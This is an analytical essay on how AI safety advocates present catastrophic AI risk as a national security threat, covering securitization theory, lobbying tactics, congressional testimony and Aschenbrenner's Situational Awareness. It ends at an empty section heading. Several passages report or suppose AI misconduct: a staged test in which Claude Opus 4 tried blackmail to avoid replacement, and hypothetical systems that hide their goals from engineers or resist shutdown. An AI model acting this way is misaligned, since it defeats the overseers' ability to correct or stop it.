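# National security framing as a political strategy of AI safety advocates

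## What the strategy is and where it came from

National security framing means presenting a problem as a threat to the state, so that security agencies and hawkish politicians treat it as their responsibility. Hawks are politicians and officials who favour strength and confrontation towards rival states, which in the American debate over artificial intelligence (AI) mainly means China. AI safety advocates press governments to prevent catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. They include nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, researchers at Washington think tanks, and some of the scientists who built the technology. From 2023 onwards, and much more after the US election of November 2024, some of these advocates presented advanced AI as a national security threat. They were betting that a government unwilling to regulate a commercial product might still act against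 a threat to the nation.

### What the advocates fear

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control over the future. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside traced it to four sources: malicious use, races between companies or states, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and "rogue AIs" that escape control. Most of the political argument is about malicious use and loss of control.

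Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. An example is a terrorist with little scientific training getting an AI system to help design and produce a deadly virus. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a system built to find new medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX.

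Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Suppose a system that helps run an electricity grid starts pursuing a goal nobody gave it and hides this from the engineers who could switch it off. Unlike misuse, this can happen without anyone intending harm. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared worrying only about misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the airplane in its 2025 comment *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*.

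The same comment points out that English separates "safety", the prevention of harm in general, from "security", which suggests an attacker, while Chinese has one word (*ānquán*) for both. This makes misuse much easier than malfunction to present as a security matter. A terrorist with a virus is a security problem by any definition, but a malfunctioning system has no enemy behind it, so an advocate has to do more to explain why a defence ministry should care about it.

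### Words, policies and agencies

A frame, as used here, is a choice of which true features of a problem to stress. The standard academic account, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), is a little broader. It describes framing as selecting some aspects of "a perceived reality" and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, who causes it, who is in the wrong and what to do. In Entman's example, American reporters covering foreign news during the Cold War treated a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its source, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy. AI can be framed the same way, with powerful models in the wrong hands as the problem, hostile states and terrorists as its source, an attack on the country as the wrong, and guarded laboratories and restricted chips as the remedy. Anything that doesn't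 fit one of these categories is left out, and Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a frame includes.

He took his best-known evidence from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. About 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it. Legislators are harder to sway because they have staff and a party line, and they remember who asked for what last year.

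People who discuss "reframing AI safety" often conflate three changes that can happen separately. Advocates can change their wording, for example by calling a test of what a chatbot knows about pathogens a security test instead of a safety test. They can change the policy they ask for, for example by dropping a demand that AI companies obtain licences and asking instead for export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to other countries. Decisions can also move from a commerce department to a defence or intelligence agency while the wording and the policy stay the same.

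President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, shows how loosely a policy's language, the body that sets its standards and its legal authority are connected. The order's language was mostly about safety, with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in its title, and it gave the writing of safety standards to a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Yet its main requirement relied on a defence statute. Defense One (2024) reported that developers of the most powerful models had to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act.

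Changing the words alone may achieve little. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned advocates in early 2025 against pitching the old agenda "with a new coat of paint". In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he expects people to notice if the head of "AI security" asks Congress for what the head of "AI safety" wanted the year before, and he thinks a new name helps only after the demands have changed. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy worried instead that the new name would come with a narrower mission.

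In political science, securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. Someone with authority declares that a thing worth protecting, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. The audience, which may be the public or a circle of politicians and generals, accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the government can do things that ordinary politics would rule out, such as suspending civil rights or going to war. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but only terrorism has been treated this way since September 2001. The theorists call a declaration a "securitizing move" until the audience has accepted it, and national security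 framing by AI safety advocates is a move of this kind.

### From humanity to the nation

In 2023 most advocates wanted to protect humanity as a whole. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists. The nuclear comparison already resembled security politics, but the proposed remedy was international. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the problem would "require global action"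 and cited successful global cooperation against nuclear war.

Parts of the US government already talked about AI in more hawkish terms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded twenty-five American texts by theme. They classed the extinction statement as an attempt to securitize AI on behalf of all humanity, and Biden's order as a document about managing risk, with 20 percent of its coded passages concerning regulation and under 2 percent militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress, about 3 percent concerned regulation and 11 percent militarization, and China came up 696 times. Counting themes in a small, hand-picked set of texts is a rough method, but the gap is wide, and it means that hawkish language about AI was in use in Washington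 years before safety advocates used it much.

Some advocates used the national security framing from the start. In Leicht's account of the "2023 playbook", they offered expert briefings to politicians who knew that they understood little about AI, and included their warnings in them. They framed the case around national security for conservatives and around reining in big technology companies for liberals. Leicht counts the founding of the British institute under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak among the method's successes.

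The Biden administration gave the advocates their best opportunity in Washington. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had funded fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation had close ties to effective altruism, a movement for data-driven philanthropy, many of whose members regard AI as a threat to human survival. Jason Matheny, a central figure, had overseen Biden's policy on technology and national security before he became head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank with a long history of defence research. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

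The network reached Republicans too. Politico named three senators as the majority leader's lieutenants on AI, and two of them were Republicans with such a fellow in their offices. A RAND researcher also said he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers "of both parties". But the most visible result was a Democratic president's executive order, which RAND staff had helped to draft. In their July 2024 platform, quoted in Fortune (2024), Republicans promised to repeal the order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

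That September, Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding documents. He accused the administration of using AI rules to control speech, referred to "woke AI 'safety' standards", and argued that the order protected established companies from competition. He also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. Because it was sent two months before an election, the letter is a poor guide to RAND's motives, but it is good evidence that a leading Republican by then saw AI safety as censorship and as a favour to large companies.

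Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of AI regulation, wrote *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* just after the election (Ball, 2024). He said that many Republicans had come to see AI safety as a progressive cultural cause, and that some wanted to abolish the US AI Safety Institute. He thought Democrats had brought this on by treating every problem as an occasion to advance every other cause. For instance, NIST's guidance on AI risk recommended that companies consult environmental and advocacy groups about trade-offs involving equity and the planet before releasing a system. He believed Republicans might still support narrow technical work on the gravest risks.

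Objections to regulating business went deeper than the quarrel over "woke" standards, and dropping every mention of bias would not have answered them. The security frame had most to offer against these objections. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht judged that Republicans had "very little" appetite for regulating a commercial technology but might have much more for making a strategic national capability safe and reliable. Advocates also could not simply wait for the Democrats to return to power. Leicht saw little sign that the party would fight for AI safety, and although voters told pollsters that they favoured safety rules, they ranked other issues far above them.

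Donald Trump, who had promised for nearly a year to revoke Biden's order, won the election in November 2024 and rescinded it in January 2025. The security frame predated his victory, which made it more valuable. Months before the election, according to VentureBeat, advocates launched a political fundraising committee called Americans for AI Safety, with a Republican consultant as co-founder and national security among its themes. Biden also issued a National Security Memorandum on AI shortly before the vote. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, it dealt directly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

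### Tactics and conviction

Some advocates adopt the frame as a tactic. They care about extinction or loss of control, but the people in power care about China, so the advocates stress whatever connects the two. AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) is unusually open about the difficulty. AE Studio, which works on technical methods for keeping AI systems under human control, had spent months pitching Republican lawmakers. In its own survey, more than 98 percent of effective altruists and researchers in the field had described themselves as something other than conservative. AE Studio asked for more "genuine conservatives" to do the explaining, and "not just people who are kinda pretending to be".

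Other people think AI really is a security problem, and would say so under any president. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, published a call for a national security agenda on frontier AI that goes well beyond checking whether companies' products are safe. Under this agenda, the United States would work out what its most dangerous enemies could do with such models, and counter it.

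It is hard to tell from outside which kind of advocate is speaking. Ben Buchanan, for example, whom Matheny brought into the Biden White House, became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He came from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, so a suspicious reader could see the China policy as a safety policy in disguise. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), that he had spent his whole career trying to keep America ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. Nothing in the record contradicts him, and the newspaper concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them.

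In 2023, Hendrycks presented AI to the public as an extinction risk for the whole world. His overview that year also warned that AI "could constitute a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists", and had a section on military arms races. Two years later, with a Republican in the White House, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opened by saying that advances in AI "are beginning to reshape national security". Hendrycks may have given an old worry more prominence because it suited the new government, because the models had become more capable and the danger more pressing, or, quite possibly, for both reasons.

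An advocate's behaviour would be more revealing where security and safety conflict, for example over whether the armed forces should adopt a powerful but unreliable system quickly to stay ahead of China. Many proposals don't require a choice between the two. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of closer monitoring of the chip supply chain. A hawk supports it as a way to stop smuggling to China, and a safety advocate supports it because it gives the government more capacity to oversee AI.

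## How catastrophic risk is restated as a security threat

Even when a hawk and a safety advocate would support the same policy, the advocate still has to get the hawk's attention, and a warning about machines escaping human control is a poor way to do that in a meeting about China. To restate the danger as a security threat, the advocate picks a threat the listener already fears, finds a spokesman the listener trusts, asks for something security agencies already have the power to do, and drops the vocabulary that marks the speaker as an outsider.

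### Threat, messenger, policy, vocabulary

Advocates have to present a threat that suits their audience. In March 2025 Mitre, a RAND vice president, testified to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers. He went straight on to how such a model would affect the balance between attack and defence in computer networks, which is that subcommittee's business.

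In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, AE Studio says it began its meetings with Republican lawmakers by explaining technical basics, such as how little engineers know about what happens inside their own models. It then gave examples of weak security at the leading laboratories and of Chinese theft of American technology, which "particularly drove home the urgency". AE Studio wanted the lawmakers to "feel the AGI" before they heard any proposal. It reports that once they did, they started suggesting remedies themselves, from more money for the US AI Safety Institute to Pentagon planning for AGI. AE Studio is describing its own meetings and does not name any of the lawmakers.

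The November 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about working with a Republican administration gave the more general advice that safety projects should emphasize their common ground with American national interests. It called fitting those interests a "moderate priority" for new proposals and said that projects should at least not ask for anything that openly opposed them.

The messenger matters too. AE Studio found Republicans receptive when it approached them as "authentically in-group". Mark Beall is the clearest case of someone with the right background. The Federation of American Scientists' short biography, *Mark Beall, Jr*, describes him as the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and a regular commentator for outlets including Fox News. He co-founded Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that briefs governments on AI, and then the fundraising committee Americans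 for AI Safety. He now runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that lobbies Congress. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*, the nonprofit's disclosures cover intelligence as well as the risks of "uncontrolled superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. They total $130,000 across four filings, a small sum by Washington standards.

Beall can make comparisons from his own experience that would sound borrowed if a computer scientist made them. In his May 2025 talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he recalled being a senior at a military high school on 11 September 2001 and later spending a lot of time in Afghanistan. He called the attacks a failure of imagination and asked his audience not to let another one happen on their watch. He can also argue for rules in terms familiar to people who dislike them. At a congressional hearing covered in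 Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, he blamed "regulatory overcorrection" for America's shortage of nuclear energy and recommended "smart guardrails today".

Messengers can harm a cause if people suspect they were hired to promote it. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, accused the AI safety movement of retaining half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". The charge fits Beall poorly, since he worked at the Pentagon before he worked for an advocacy group, but few listeners will check his work history.

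Advocates then ask for specific policies. The Forum post said that a Trump administration might well accept registries of advanced chips, rewards for reporting smuggling, and a requirement that chip distributors check who their customers are, all of which extend export controls the government already enforces. It predicted that treaties devoted purely to AI safety would fail. An existing office can also take on AI without waiting for a new law. Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* describes how, under Biden, the office that counters weapons of mass destruction reported to the president on AI that could help terrorists or foreign adversaries build them.

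In an October 2023 letter to a federal advisory committee, Larsen (2023), then head of the Center for AI Policy, restated catastrophic risk as a security threat but left the policy requests unchanged. He wrote that smarter-than-human AI posed "serious national security risks", and he counted misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals contrary to their designers' intentions, as a key part of those risks. He asked for a new federal office, licences for frontier models, export controls, and a power to pause dangerous projects in a national security emergency. Only the export controls relied mainly on powers that an agency was already using. The other requests belonged to the regulatory programme that Republicans would soon reject.

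The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends "keeping AIs under human control" in place of "AI alignment", and "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" in place of "existential risk". The advice is meant for everyday conversations, but such jargon also gets advocates into trouble in Washington. When Gladstone AI published a report for the State Department in March 2024, a critic went through the online history of Edouard Harris, one of its authors. According to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, she pointed out that he had called the "paperclip maximizer" a "very deep and interesting question" on the forum LessWrong. This thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips is commonplace in the AI safety community, but it gave outsiders a reason to laugh at the report.

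Some advocates reject this caution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In "Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?", on the book's website, they report that national security professionals and former Washington officials reacted well to advance copies, although people who agree to endorse a book are a friendly sample. The Center for AI Safety also keeps the word "extinction" on its list, so the two camps disagree less than it seems. Blunt language may not mark the speaker as an insider the way jargon does.

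### Three versions of the threat

Advocates who restate catastrophic risk as a security threat usually describe one of three threats: a hostile state, a weapon of mass destruction, or an AI system that is itself the enemy.

The hostile state is the easiest threat to picture because it has a flag and a leader. In a talk in May and again before a House committee in June, Beall described watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech from his Pentagon office in 2018 and spotting *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He also told the committee of an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China the year before (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The policies that follow directly from this threat are tighter export controls, better security at the laboratories,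 identity checks on customers who rent computing power, and an end to research partnerships with institutions tied to the Chinese army. A safety advocate can want all of these because they keep dangerous capabilities in fewer hands. But none of them limits what an American company may build, and a listener who accepts this account of the threat has a good reason to want American companies to build faster.

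Advocates bring those companies into the security framing by comparing AI to weapons of mass destruction. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the Gladstone report, warned of "entirely new categories" of risk that were either like weapons of mass destruction or helped people to make them. This description is broad enough to cover loss of control as well as terrorism. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau had commissioned the report, which used the bureau's concepts. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The report defined an AI breakout timeline as the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best in existence. It outlined a regime that would keep this at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, under worst-case assumptions.

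Comparing AI to nuclear material suggests regulating it in similar ways. The plan included supply chain controls, a new US agency with the power to license AI development, criminal and civil liability, and an international agency to verify compliance. The comparison is weakest on detection. Beall himself noted in his May talk that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, while AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. Thresholds also become outdated quickly. Within a year of the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, judged roughly comparable to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a more capable model than the original GPT-4.

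In the last version, the adversary is the AI system itself rather than a foreign government or terrorist. In May, Beall asked his audience to imagine a system that had goals nobody programmed and resisted every attempt to shut it down. If it escaped, he said, "no army can defeat it". RAND turned a similar idea into a war game. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, named Robot Insurgency, in which players formed a simulated committee of the National Security Council and recommended a government response. The name is well chosen because American officials have far more experience with insurgencies than with misaligned AI.

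This version implies a need for government tests for loss of control, large sums for research on keeping AI systems controllable, and agreement with China. The last of these conflicts with the first version, which treats China as the enemy, because the United States needs China's cooperation if the enemy is the AI. Beall's solution is to distinguish two races: a commercial and military one against China, which the United States should win, and a race to superintelligence, which sets humanity against its own creation and "cannot be won – only survived", as Beall (2025) put it in his written statement to the House committee. Other advocates adopted the distinction within weeks. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), an opinion piece by the AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy, used it to urge Donald Trump to back a ban on superintelligence. Hausenloy appealed to Trump's record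 as a dealmaker and his hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize, and suggested threatening cyberattacks on any data centre that broke the deal.

Beall also adjusts his message to his audience. In May, before technologists and policymakers, he called for a "grand bargain with the Chinese" and raised the possibility of nationalising AI development. In his written statement to the committee in June, he said that the country "may need a treaty" and that a nation developing superintelligence could bring on "an existential crisis". When he spoke to the committee that day, he changed the written statement's "existential challenge" to a "strategic challenge" and dropped the word "existential" before "crisis". He proposed a "narrow dialogue" with China and assured members that he was not suggesting "Facebook friend requests". His spoken testimony was also more practical, as he asked Congress to set up a classified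 programme to measure the risk of loss of control and of weaponization, a request that does not appear in his written statement.

### One test result in three wordings

At the same hearing Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, presented results that show how much the wording matters. Anthropic had tested several models on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, scoring them out of 100. Its own Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, from May, scored over 80. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 17, and the updated R1 about 22. An advocate could present these results to three audiences as follows.

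| Audience | Wording | Policy it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | One company's score on pathogen tasks went from about 50 to over 80 in three months. Safeguards have to improve at least as fast. | Required tests and safety thresholds for every frontier developer, American ones included |
| A defence committee | Commercial AI now scores highly on tasks involved in making a pandemic pathogen. The government should know what these models can do before terrorists find out. | Government testing with access to classified expertise, and money for biodefence |
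| A China hawk | China's DeepSeek has released a model that is getting better at dangerous biology and rarely refuses questions about biological weapons. | Tighter export controls on chips |

Every row is accurate, but the China hawk's version depends on a different test. On the pathogen score alone, the Chinese models were the least worrying of the group. Clark's case against them was based on their willingness to help. Of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, the updated R1 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. This is a large difference, though from a small set of questions. The one exception on skill was a weaponization test, where R1 did better than the newest Claude models on the hardest questions.

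The remedies, like the wordings, are not interchangeable. Export controls might slow DeepSeek's next model, but they would not recall R1 or stop a terrorist from misusing an American model. Required safety thresholds would constrain Anthropic but not DeepSeek. Government testing could cover both companies, but testing alone does not prevent harm.

Clark gave the committee all the numbers, including those that reflected worst on his own company's models. His requests came in an order that suited a China committee: export controls, then federal testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, and then faster use of AI by the intelligence agencies. He also presented loss of control in a way that suited the committee. In a staged test, Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and Clark said that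 models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He concluded that America could manage this kind of risk at home but "can't manage it in China". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and sells models to American intelligence agencies, so this wording also served its commercial interests.

### The argument for the strategy

Advocates seldom write out the whole case for working this way. Put together from their advice to one another, it goes roughly like this:

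1. Security agencies have large budgets, which Congress is reluctant to cut.
2. The president and the security agencies already have legal powers over chips, exports and defence contractors, so some measures need no new law.
3. Politicians in both parties worry about China and about weapons of mass destruction.
4. Security agencies can act faster than legislatures, and AI is developing too fast for ordinary lawmaking.
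5. Therefore advocates will get more protection, and get it sooner, by treating AI as a security threat than by asking for ordinary regulation.

The Forum post correctly notes that the Defense Department has far more money than the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, and that Republicans are less likely to cut Defense's budget. But most of that budget goes to military needs. Beall asked the House committee for tests of loss of control and also for a military "twice as lethal at half the cost", and a general would obviously fund the military improvements first. AE Studio wanted the government to fund safety research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. It admitted that it had hesitated to lobby for its own line of work.

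Existing legal powers cover only the first part of what most advocates want. In the Gladstone plan, the executive branch could set up temporary safeguards and supply chain controls within one to three years, but the licensing agency and the liability rules needed Congress. A president can also decline to use existing authority, which the Trump administration had in both May and September 2026. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, writes that in May Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have regulated frontier models. In September the White House issued an order on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

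Bipartisan concern about AI is easiest to find where China is involved. At the June 2025 hearing, the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat introduced a joint bill to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of federal agencies. Signs of such concern about catastrophic risk are weaker. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an AI safety lobbyist reports that Republican staffers "weren't hostile" in 2025 but were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position.

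Advocates may overestimate how much they need to restate catastrophic risk as a security threat for lawmakers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a discussion on AI and American power that a House subcommittee held in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The only remark the article reports from Beall, a safety advocate, is a warning that Congress risked losing the country's competitive edge. If that is a fair summary of what he said, Beall was still talking about competition even though a hawk had raised the possibility of catastrophe.

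The Gladstone report argued that events could overtake an ordinary policy before it took effect. Some evidence suggests that security agencies act faster once they are alarmed. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an essay from 2026, says that the government acted "immediately and strongly, if capriciously" after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials that spring. Without an alarm, agencies can be slow. The State Department commissioned the Gladstone report in October 2022, and it became public in March 2024. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those seventeen months. This record is a problem for people who fear a catastrophe that gives no second chance, because a government that moves quickly only after a shock may act too late.

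Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion could still fail, because security agencies may not recognise loss of control as their kind of problem. An AI system that has escaped its developers has no capital city to threaten, no leader to sanction and no foreign sponsor to blame, and it may be running on an American company's servers. Beall concedes that the race to superintelligence is "alien to our strategic thinking". The June hearing showed how quickly a listener can recast the danger as a threat from a foreign enemy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and explained that it showed the last of humankind fighting an AI army that had escaped human control. Within a few sentences he was warning that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". He then returned to the original danger, saying that neither American nor Chinese AI should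 come out until it was known to be safe, and announced a bill to that effect.

One reply is that security agencies already deal with dangers that don't come from another state, such as pandemics and insurgencies. Another, from AE Studio, is that an AGI outside human control would threaten American sovereignty "just as much as a Chinese-built one". A defence official can accept either argument and still lack the right tools, because deterrence requires an opponent with something to lose and export controls only restrict foreign buyers. To prevent an American laboratory from losing control of its own system, someone must have the power to inspect the laboratory and order it to stop, which is close to the regulation that the security framing was supposed to make unnecessary.

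In October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The choice suits advocates of the security frame because the director is the most senior US intelligence official. Trump said the force's job is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

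## Two detailed doctrines: Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy

Two long texts describe what a government should do if it accepts that superintelligence is a national security matter. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that the United States should win the race to build it. Nine months later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the great powers should stop one another from finishing it. All of these writers worry about losing control of AI, and all borrow from nuclear history. Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the building of the atomic bomb, while Hendrycks and his colleagues rely mainly on the stand-off that followed.

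### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that OpenAI treated this as a leak. He then founded a fund to invest in AGI and released his 165-page essay alongside it, so he had a financial as well as a reputational stake in his forecast.

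The argument starts from trends in what AI can do. Aschenbrenner counts tenfold increases in "effective compute" and multiplies the gains from different sources, as Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. For example, ten times as much computing power and algorithms that are ten times as efficient give a hundredfold increase. Extending the trend, he found AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. AI systems would then take over AI research and, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, produce superintelligence about a year later. Kannegieter (2024) objected on the legal site Lawfare that the assumptions behind this timing needed more scrutiny. The rest of the argument depends on these assumptions, because if AI improves gradually, a country a few months behind is only slightly weaker.

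In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on military power, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military research into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, if new sensors located every submarine and swarms of tiny drones disabled an enemy's missiles before launch.

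The Gulf War shows how much a wide technological gap helps an army that has already built the weapons, but it offers little evidence about how fast a country could turn a smarter model into weapons its troops can use. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point with the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used much more effectively in the Second.

Aschenbrenner did not think America's lead was safe. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, and it could already make adequate AI chips, though at two to three times the cost for the same performance. It could also steal the algorithms. He thought someone could pass on the essential recipe for a frontier model in a one-hour call, and that a thief might not even need the recipe, because a finished model is a large file that can be copied. In *Lock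 Down the Labs* he complained that the leading laboratories judged their security against that of "random tech startups". In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that without better barriers they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders cannot easily check whether he was right, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the frontier laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", a strong judgement that does not itself document a theft.

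His remedy is a government-led effort that he calls The Project, and he expected it to be under way by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, he says this needn't mean literal nationalisation. The laboratories might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, which would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He gives several reasons for putting the government in charge:

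- No private company could withstand Chinese espionage at full strength.
- Nobody should leave what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction under the command of "random CEOs".
- Rival companies would have trouble agreeing to slow down together.
- Regulation would be too slow for a crisis that he compares to fighting a war.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner trusts old institutions such as courts and the military's duty to refuse illegal orders more than any company's board, although a government with superintelligence could also threaten its own citizens.

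Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He supports it with two precedents in which the US government acted late and then on a huge scale. In early 2020 officials dismissed Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full atomic bomb effort began only in December 1941. But Aschenbrenner also calls The Project the only "sane" option and wants it to start early, so he is recommending it as well as predicting it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay, also argues that such writing makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

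The idea spread quickly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. The government has so far done much less than the commission recommended. Trump's Super Intelligence Force of October 2026 is a task force, and the leading laboratories still compete with each other.

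Aschenbrenner also expects a lead over China to give developers time for safety work. They might need to pause for six months just as AI is improving fastest, or devote a large part of their computing power to research on controlling it. A country could do this with a two-year lead, but with only two months it would expect its rival to overtake it during the pause. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because each side will be too tempted to cheat if a few months are decisive. He would have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win before offering China a deal, in which China would accept limits on AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

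By this reasoning, the plan was soon in trouble. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind in 2025, much closer to two months than to two years. Better security would preserve that lead but wouldn't lengthen it much. A lead also helps safety only if the person in charge is willing to use it to slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which the safety measurements look ambiguous and someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months, but then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He leaves open what the person in charge should do.

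### Three parts of Superintelligence Strategy

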